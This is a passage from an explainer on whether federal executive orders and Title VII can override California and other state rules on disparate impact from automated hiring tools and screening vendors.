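California's approach to vendors closely resembles Judge Lin's in *Mobley*. Under the state's regulations, an agent can be someone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf, including through an automated system. Even if a vendor persuaded the Ninth Circuit to reject Lin's reading of federal law, California's rule would remain in effect.

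### Can Washington stop the states?

Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, or whether those rules are unconstitutional. In December 2025, another executive order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The second order criticised Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that the law might force AI models to produce false results. Neither order can repeal a state law by itself.

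Title VII makes it difficult to argue that federal employment law overrides state disparate impact rules, because it leaves state discrimination law in place unless that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids. The federal government would therefore have to show that a state's disparate impact rule makes employers discriminate intentionally, which is close to what the Office of Legal Counsel says about the federal rule. That would be hard to show where an employer can comply by validating its tool or by dropping a criterion that doesn't predict performance. But if the Supreme Court accepted the Office's constitutional argument, state rules would be vulnerable too, because the equal protection clause applies directly to the states.
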